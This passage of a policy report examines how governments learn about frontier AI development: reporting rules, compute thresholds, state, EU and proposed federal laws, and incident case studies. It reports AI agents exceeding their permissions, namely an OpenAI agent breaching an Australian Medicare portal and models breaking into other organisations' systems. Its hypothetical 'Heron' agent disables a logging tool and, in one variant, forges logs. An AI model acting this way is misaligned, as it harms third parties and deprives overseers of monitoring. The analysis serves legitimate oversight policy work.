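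Safeguards matter little once somebody has copied a model's weights. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run, and that the weights of the leading freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that knows how well a company guards its weights can decide whether to offer help from its intelligence agencies or object to the company training a more dangerous model. In September 2024, Belfield reported that no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. A government that doesn't know how secure a developer is may be reassured when the developer withholds a model, unaware that a foreign intelligence service has already stolen it.

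### Automated research and internal governance

AI systems do a growing share of the work of building AI systems. Officials need to know how large that share is and how it affects the speed of progress so they can decide how soon rules and defences must be ready. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) observes that reporting rules either cover internal research poorly or do not specify which indicators to report. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

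A single indicator can mislead a government. Anthropic's chief executive has said that AI wrote about 90 per cent of the company's code, but a government could learn little from that figure about who chose the experiments or checked the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three measures: how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power. A government needs the second measure to interpret the first, because a company where AI does most of the research and people check the important steps is in a different position from one where nobody checks.

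Internal governance covers who may use the strongest models, which uses the company forbids, who can stop a launch and what happens to an employee who raises an alarm. Knowing these rules helps officials decide how far to rely on what the company tells them. For instance, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test whether Claude Mythos Preview would behave as intended before using it widely inside the company, and officials who know this can ask whether a day was enough. Without any knowledge of internal rules, officials also can't tell whether a small group of insiders has been using a very powerful system for its own ends.

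### What developers could disclose, and what it would cost them

Charnock and colleagues turned these concerns into a list of questions in four categories. They also asked what a developer would risk by answering and how to reduce that risk.

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Main risks | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from those on sale; scores on tests of AI research | Rivals learn the company's strategy and speed up their own work | Tell regulators first and publish later; give summaries in place of raw figures |
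| Usage | Which tasks models do; how long they work without human direction | Rivals copy working methods; heavy automation attracts criticism | Publish a broad summary and give trusted outsiders the details |
| Safety mitigations | What monitoring exists; attempts to defeat it | Attackers, or a misbehaving model, learn how to get round it | Publish a redacted version and send the full one securely |
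| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff report concerns | The company stops examining itself closely, to avoid having bad news to publish | Let outside reviewers keep their findings confidential |

One proposal suggests four priorities for companies unwilling to answer every question: what worrying behaviour the developer watches for and how it would respond, how much the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public models, what safety measures apply, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Documents published with each new model would not be enough, because they would leave out research that never leads to a particular product.

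The framework has two weaknesses. Until the risks of disclosure are clearer, it lets companies decide which information goes to the public and which goes only to regulators, even though companies have reasons to hide some of it. It also depends on companies answering honestly. Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify a report, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record can embarrass them later. A misleading report would embarrass a developer only if contrary evidence came out, and that evidence would have to come from somewhere other than the reports.

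### One model, seen from outside

Suppose a developer trains a model. The developer must send a confidential report on internal use every 90 days, but nobody has to tell the government about a training run in advance.

| Date | Inside the company | What an outsider knows |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Training begins | The company owns many chips |
| 2 April | Tests show that Heron finds software flaws far better than any model on sale | Nothing new |
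| 15 April | Staff put Heron to work on code and experiments for its successor | Nothing new |
| 20 May | A Heron agent switches off a logging tool to finish a task; engineers notice two days later | Nothing, unless the law treats this as a safety incident or an employee speaks up |
| 14 July | The company sends its 90-day report | The regulator learns that Heron is in use; the public still does not |
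| 15 July | The company releases Heron with a document giving test results | Everyone can read the scores and try the model; its earlier use is visible only if the company describes it |
| 1 August | Heron's successor goes into internal use | Nothing about the successor |

The public learns of Heron's ability to find flaws 104 days after the company does. The regulator learns of it only one day before the public, because the 90 days from the start of internal use happen to end on 14 July. By the time independent researchers have examined Heron, the company is relying on a newer system.

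If officials had been notified of the training run, they would have known in January to expect a model. Charnock and colleagues propose requiring an early report whenever there is a significant change. Under that rule, officials could have been warned in April, but Heron's developer would have judged whether the change was significant. A regulator could remove some of that discretion by defining the trigger itself. For example, it might require a report within days whenever an internal model beats every public one by a set margin on tests of hacking or biological knowledge.

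### How a compute threshold ages

Any reporting rule has to specify whom it covers. Legislators have usually done this with a compute threshold, which applies the rule to models or developers that exceed a set amount of computation in training. This amount is commonly measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. California and New York set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union sets one at 10²⁵. A developer can estimate its computation before training starts, but it often learns what a model can do only afterwards.

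The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The computation needed for a given capability then falls to a sixth each year:

- At the start, the capability needs 10²⁶ operations and sits exactly at the threshold.
- After one year it needs 10²⁶ ÷ 6, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵.
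- After two years it needs 10²⁶ ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴.

A legislature could respond by cutting the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵. At the sixfold rate, the lower threshold would cover the capability for about 15 months from the start (log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.3 years). Barnett cites estimates of the rate from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The lower threshold would last about two years at the slowest rate and less than seven months at the fastest.

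The figures that Anthropic released on 4 December 2026 suggest that the problem has already arrived. Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. Another user, replying to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. Even so, frontier models now fall on both sides of the line meant to identify them. Our World in Data put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, far above the line.

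Besides improving efficiency, a developer can stay under a computation threshold by training a small model to imitate a large one, or by letting a model work longer on each problem, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains. Adapting an existing model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train it originally.

Anthropic has supported a 10²⁵ threshold for large developers since June 2026. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a 10²⁶ threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. The technology investor David Sacks objects that a draft bill with this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according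 to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection is reasonable in the long run, because repeatedly lowering the threshold to include the most efficient leading developer will also bring in small companies with ordinary models.

A threshold based on training computation is still a reasonable way to identify which companies should be talking to the government. Once a large developer is in regular contact, the government can ask about all its important models, including those trained with little computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) defends computation as a first filter, but not as a way of governing what happens to a model after training. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to plan for replacing computation as the measure, as well as for updating the threshold.

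### The case for looking early

Barnett goes further and argues that governments could lose all ability to restrain AI development. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to developing more advanced AI. The regime he considers would ban training above a set amount of computation and gather AI chips into monitored data centres.

Four kinds of development could make that unworkable. Chips could spread too widely to track. Better methods could let developers train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters. Someone could build a dangerous model, after which nobody could prove to a rival state that every copy was gone. Or it could become politically impossible, as economies come to depend on AI and the companies grow more influential. Many of these changes are hard to reverse, and Barnett thinks a government may see no sign that it is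 about to pass the point of no return. He concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for clearer signals.

If no signal would ever show that the moment had come, this reasoning supports acting at any date, however early. That is a weakness because some of Barnett's measures, such as limiting direct chip sales to small buyers, are expensive. His case is much stronger for visibility, because a government can repeal a reporting rule that turns out to be pointless, and reports on capabilities and incidents might supply some of the missing signals. Barnett also accepts that close monitoring of training matters less to governments that are content with lower assurance and rely mainly on lawsuits or company reports.

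### Documents, people and inspectors

Published documents have the most readers. Researchers, customers and rival companies can compare a developer's claims with their own experience of its products, and one of them may spot a contradiction that a small regulator would miss. But a company will not publish its weak points, and outsiders have no experience of a model that only its staff can use.

Confidential reports can include a developer's weak points because they go to officials who may lawfully keep secrets. Developers submit them on a schedule, even when no product is about to launch. The reports can't reveal anything the company has missed or chosen to leave out.

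An official who interviews a model's builders and testers separately can hear doubts that a summary omitted or played down, and can follow up vague answers immediately. Staff may still protect the company by withholding information, though, and an interviewer who doesn't understand the work won't recognise a vague answer. Barnett lists interview programmes among the options for governments, but notes that controls aimed at people would become much less effective if AI took over the research. Interviews would also become less useful, because fewer employees would know what was going on.

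Whistleblowers are a government's best hope of discovering that a company's leaders are lying, because they need nobody's permission to speak. They can also expose wrongdoing that the leaders don't know about. They are no use for routine supervision, since silence may mean that all is well, that nobody has noticed a problem or that everyone is afraid to speak. Contracts can create that fear. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to agree never to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. The company then dropped the terms. Whether a government learns anything from whistleblowers therefore depends on their legal protection. Bommasani and colleagues treat such protection as a way of learning things that developers do not disclose themselves.

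A resident inspector can see events as they happen, including those nobody writes down. In the Heron example, an inspector with access to the logs might have noticed the missing entries in May. Barnett suggests a continuous presence modelled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. Anthropic plans something similar with private evaluators, who would get access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have.

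Nuclear experience also shows the limits of on-site inspection. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, even though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the site. An inspector at an AI company would have to find signs of a serious problem among an enormous number of actions by AI agents, and would not see work the company ran on someone else's computers.

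If a government could set up only two of these channels, confidential reports and protected whistleblowers would be a good pair. The reports put the company's account on record, so an employee who knows it is false can dispute specific claims. Inspectors cost more and need scarcer skills, so it makes sense to place them first where companies use internal models for their most sensitive work.

### Secrets, leaks and evidence that is hard to read

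Developers usually keep their training computation confidential for competitive reasons, and McCandlish accepted that revealing Anthropic's would do the company some harm. But what developers keep secret changes over time. They used to guard their records of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI published its record in November 2026, and Anthropic followed twelve days later.

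METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much can remain hidden even when a company cooperates. METR's researchers had extensive access and could publish their highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker one for withholding it from a government, which has no competing product. Officials sometimes leave for jobs in industry, so they would need strict rules on what information they could take with them.

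Government secrets also get stolen. In January 2024, hackers broke into a US government system that held the security plans of chemical plants. The agency that ran it found no sign that the hackers had taken data but could not rule out that they had seen it. A database describing every frontier developer's safeguards would be at least as attractive a target. Officials can reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive material at the company and taking no copies. They have little reason to hold model weights for reporting purposes, and reports of successful attacks on safeguards can leave out how to repeat them.

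The hardest objection to answer is that officials may not understand the information they receive. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Even a simple number can be misleading. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better), but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's capability index, 149 against 137, because it gained so much from later training. A regulator that set a limit between the two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan uses such cases to argue against limits based on loss alone.

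This is a good argument against rules that let a single technical measure decide how a model is treated, but a weaker one against reporting itself, because some of the most useful facts need little interpretation. An official can understand without a theory of machine intelligence that a company has a model much better at hacking than any on sale, that it began using the model in April, or that one of its AI agents switched off the logs.

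## What do current and proposed laws require developers to report?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that make large AI developers tell the authorities about the risks of their models. The American laws mainly require developers to disclose their own safety plans and report the worst incidents. The European law also lets officials test a model themselves and have it taken off the market. Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026, but members had put forward three serious proposals, each of which would let the federal government block a dangerous model.

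### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It follows the approach that Bommasani and colleagues called "trust but verify," in which companies design and publish their own safety practices and officials check the claims.

The law covers any developer that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessment with each new model.

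The law does not prescribe what a good framework contains. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of the bill that developers need only explain whether and how they assess and manage such risks. However, a company breaks the law if it doesn't follow the framework it has published. California can therefore enforce companies' commitments, but each company decides what to commit to and can keep those commitments minimal.

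Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state agency that handles earthquakes and wildfires, a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) points out that the law does not define "internal use". The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies.

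All frontier developers, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

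If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Only the last kind of incident can qualify before anyone is harmed, which is the law's most serious omission for a government that wants to act before harm occurs. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in California, the developer would not have to file an incident report with OES unless someone died or was injured as a result.

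OES also receives little detail. According to Inside Global Tech, a report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. California's public-records law does not apply to these reports. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that OES will instead publish an anonymised annual summary for the governor and legislature. SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who disclose a serious danger.

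### New York and Illinois follow

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amendment in March 2026, and IAPP's *The new frontier* describes the amendment as bringing the state "neatly into alignment with California". The bill that legislators first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not include that ban.

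New York will require faster reporting than California. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. New York did not adopt California's protection for whistleblowers.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), the law follows the transparency requirements of California and New York, which make developers describe their safety work, and adds mandatory third-party audits from 2028. OpenAI had opposed similar bills elsewhere but endorsed this one, calling it a kind of reverse federalism in which a few large states set the national rule.

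### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate models that used less, which allows it to include unusually efficient ones.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the threshold. Because companies plan their computing power in advance, the notice can arrive well before the model is finished. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

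The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these general duties into specific steps. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework, and a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. Their deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm, and runs from when they learn that their model was involved:

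- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The Code covers the theft that SB 53 leaves out. But the Act applies to companies that put models on the European market, so a model that its developer uses only internally may fall outside it.

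| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Providers of models presumed to carry systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission |
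| What they report | Framework, risk summaries, internal-use assessments, critical incidents | Framework, risk summaries, critical incidents | Notice of the model, framework, model report, serious incidents |
| To whom | The public and OES | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office; for incidents, national authorities as well |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
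| What stays confidential | Incident reports and internal-use summaries; companies may redact published documents | Companies may redact published documents | Trade secrets and most of what companies send to officials |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can the regulator stop a release? | No | No | No approval needed beforehand, but the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

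Large companies face much higher penalties in Europe than in California. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue risks $1 million for one violation in California, or 0.005 per cent of its revenue, and $600 million in Europe. A $1 million fine is unlikely to change the plans of a company that expects to earn billions from a launch, although several violations would cost more and a public lawsuit could hurt it in other ways.

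### One model under three laws

Training of the imaginary model Heron began on 12 January. If its developer meant to sell Heron in Europe and knew from the start how much computation it would use, the developer would have to notify the Commission by 26 January. It would not have to notify any American state that early. The discovery on 2 April that Heron was exceptionally good at finding software flaws would not count as an incident anywhere, because nothing had yet happened as a result of that ability. OES would learn of the discovery only if the developer mentioned it in its next summary on internal use. A bill introduced in the US House on 25 June 2026 would fill this gap by requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

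The episode in May, when a Heron agent switched off a logging tool, would probably go unreported too. Nobody was hurt, so in California only the rule on deception could apply, and an agent that openly switches off a tool to finish a job has not clearly deceived anyone. If the agent had also forged log entries to hide the interruption, the developer would have to judge whether the forgery showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the developer decided that it did, and made that decision on 22 May, when engineers noticed the problem, the report would be due in California by 6 June and in New York, once its law is in force, by 25 May. If the developer decided otherwise, neither state would learn that the question had come up. In Europe, the forgery would probably not count as a serious incident, since it harmed nobody and the weights stayed where they were.

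A legislature that wants more warnings would do better to widen the definition of an incident than to shorten the reporting deadline, because a shorter deadline makes no difference when a company concludes that it has nothing to report.

### What regulators have done so far

OES has had its new role for less than a year, and its first annual summary of incidents is not due until 2027. The fullest account of the law's early implementation is in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). It describes how the state is still making basic choices, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how to sort incoming information about incidents.

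The Carnegie report is favorable toward SB 53. It says policymakers risk locking in the wrong policies if they make rules too early and leaving people exposed if they make them too late. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Even so, the report says California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

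The report's list of contributors suggests that few people have the relevant expertise. One writer has since joined OES, and another has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser who had proposed private certifiers, now works at OpenAI.

The European Commission could not fine developers for breaking the new duties during the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require changes. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk, and it can fine a company that ignores such a request. Unlike OES, the Commission can therefore act on what it learns, but it still has to find the problem, often after the model is on sale.

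American states are also trying to act without AI-specific laws. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. A court order could let a state halt development, a power SB 53 does not grant. But a lawsuit is a slow way to deal with a model that may launch next month, and the judge would have to rely on the facts the state had managed to obtain.

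### The fight over federal preemption

Under federal preemption, a law passed by Congress displaces state laws on the same subject. Preemption has dominated the American debate because, until 2026, most proposals to preempt state AI laws offered little to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump tried to discourage state laws with Executive Order 14365, which raised the prospect of withholding federal funds from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. Colorado, Utah and Texas narrowed or rolled back legislation, but California, New York and Illinois did not, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

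In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft Great American AI Act that would make duties like those in the three states national and establish CAISI, the federal testing body, in statute. CAISI would receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section*. It would license private "independent verification organizations" to audit developers, and developers would risk a penalty of $1 million per violation. In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years.

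Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). If the federal rules proved too weak, the states could not have corrected them for three years, which is a long time in this field.

On 23 July the sponsors introduced the safety parts of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower clause and four cosponsors from both parties. The narrower clause would have overridden new state laws on third-party audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, but generally left states free to regulate how people use AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. The bill also included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment.

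A Senate draft in September paired a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). But Congress was far from agreement. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills that month.

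Developers have also tried to shape the law. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. He also feared that passing a weak law would use up the political opportunity to pass a strong one.

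### Three federal proposals in December 2026

None of the three bills under consideration in early December would preempt stronger state laws. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

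| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Senator Schiff (Democrat) |
| Stage | Updated summary published 19 November | Outline published 19 November, draft text about two weeks later | Introduced 3 December |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
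| Federal standard | No binding safety standards | Models must meet standards set by government | A model needs approval before release |
| Who can block a model | The federal government | The Commerce Secretary | The federal government, by refusing approval |

The bills differ most in what happens if the government does nothing. MONITOR would require developers to get a license, so one that received no answer could not launch. FRONTIER would instead give the government a power to block launches, so a developer could normally go ahead unless an official objected. An understaffed regulator would therefore delay safe models under MONITOR and miss dangerous ones under FRONTIER. The Institute for Security and Technology made a similar point in its comments on OpenAI's blueprint, saying that a compulsory government evaluation is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows.

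SAFE would require the earliest testing, before internal as well as public deployment. Its evaluators would have examined Heron before 15 April, when the model started work on its own successor. MONITOR's approval requirement would apply to the public launch, three months later. SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and make it "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company could not defend itself by saying it never told the model to do the damage.

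The drawback of SAFE is that most duties would begin only 18 months after enactment, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Until then, the Secretary could halt models but would lack the standards and routine testing needed to judge when to do so. A short duty to report dangerous capabilities and new internal deployments could begin much sooner, since companies already have the information.

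Any of the three proposals that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both houses, but any law will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Only SAFE had a Republican sponsor in early December, although Trahan was still talking to Obernolte.

### Does disclosure leave the decision with the company?

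Critics of SB 53 say that it lets the state see a company make a dangerous decision but gives it no way to change that decision. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that the state's ability to see such decisions is also limited. The law has no systematic way to verify compliance, the paper says, so enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The paper also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

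Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it will release a model if its chief executive considers the benefits greater than the risks. It then reports in a published risk summary that the model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus and that the chief executive has approved the release, and launches the model. If every statement is true, the developer has followed its framework, and SB 53 gives California no power to stop the release. Real frameworks are more careful than this, but developers can revise them as long as they publish any significant change, with a justification, within 30 days.

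The best argument for disclosure is that a government can make little use of a power to block if it doesn't know what to block. Reports also help people other than regulators. For example, an insurer may raise its price, or a hospital may refuse to buy, because of what a report discloses. Once several companies have published frameworks describing their methods, officials can turn the best methods into a common standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus around publishing such frameworks, even as governments have moved away from talk of licensing.

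This defence justifies SB 53 as a first step, but it does not show that disclosure is enough, because customers and insurers can protect themselves against only some dangers. A hospital that refuses to buy a model is not protected from a criminal who uses that model to attack the hospital's computers. Somebody has to be able to act for people who could be harmed despite having no dealings with the developer, and under the American state laws nobody can do so before a model is released.

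### Cost, timing and conflicting rules

Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the "aggressive auditing regime" and data sharing in the Great American AI Act could expose trade secrets and private records, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Engine, which speaks for startups, adds that rules for the largest models also affect small companies that build products on them. A rule that delays a new model or raises its price may hurt a startup that has never trained a model.

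These costs are real, but they depend on what the law requires. Sending OES a summary of an assessment the company has already made costs little. An audit takes staff time and exposes secrets to outsiders. A licence can cost the most, because each week of delay may lose a large developer millions in sales. The cost argument is therefore much stronger against MONITOR than against SB 53, and it is strongest if the government is slow.

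A second objection is that "the tests don't exist yet", which is how the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends private verifiers. The article argues that experts can learn a great deal by attacking a model, but cannot say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. If so, a legislature that wrote today's tests into law would probably be enforcing the wrong ones in two years. That is a reason to let a regulator revise its standards without a new statute, as SAFE would. It is also a reason for caution about licences, since officials would have to approve or refuse models on weak evidence. But a developer that launches without a licence relies on the same weak evidence and has a financial interest in reading it favourably.

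Companies fear having to follow fifty different sets of rules. Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for a single national law that would protect people and support innovation. On frontier safety, however, the states have so far copied each other. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that their similar laws could amount to a national standard in practice. A company that can meet New York's 72-hour reporting deadline can also meet California's 15-day one, and California's SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a suitable federal reporting standard in place of its own.

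The conflict would become serious if one state required what another prohibited, or if several required separate audits of the same model. Congress could prevent most of this without banning stronger state laws by creating a single federal form and office for incident reports and giving states access to the reports. Companies would save the cost of duplicate filings, and a state that thought the federal response too weak could still pass its own law.

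## What happens when a company learns of a danger before the government does?

In February 2026, an 18-year-old in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge killed eight people and herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during training and testing. In each case, a company had information that officials might have used to protect people, and no law clearly required the company to tell them.

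| Case | Date of the event | When the company knew | When the authorities knew | Rule on reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, Australia | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 11 September, from an email sent the day before | Australia had no dedicated AI safety law; EU duty uncertain |
| Hugging Face | From 11 July 2026 | Warning signs in late May; link to its models on 20 July | Of the attack, before 21 July; of OpenAI's part in it, on 21 July at the latest | US state laws arguably did not apply; EU duty uncertain |
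| Claude and three organisations | From April 2026 | 23 to 24 July | No date published; Anthropic told the public on 30 July | California's law probably did not apply; EU duty uncertain |
| Tumbler Ridge | 10 February 2026 | June 2025, when it closed the account | After the shooting | OpenAI's own threshold for calling the police |

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages the government released to parliament.

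During a review of billions of past agent runs, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or personal information, and offered a briefing.

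OpenAI sent its message to an inbox that Services Australia checked once a day, and the agency read it on 11 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

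The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI said it had wanted to give the agencies a full account once its investigation was over, but conceded that it should have shared early findings sooner. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026), and its chief strategy officer appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

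A company's wish for a complete account is a poor reason not to warn a victim who could act on a partial one. Services Australia's staff confirmed on 15 September that the weakness in the portal was real. OpenAI had known about it for a month before the agency did, and during that month anyone else who found it could have used it.

A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have brought the news 26 days earlier, on 15 August. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, or the Australian government's own delay.

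### Hugging Face and the American state laws

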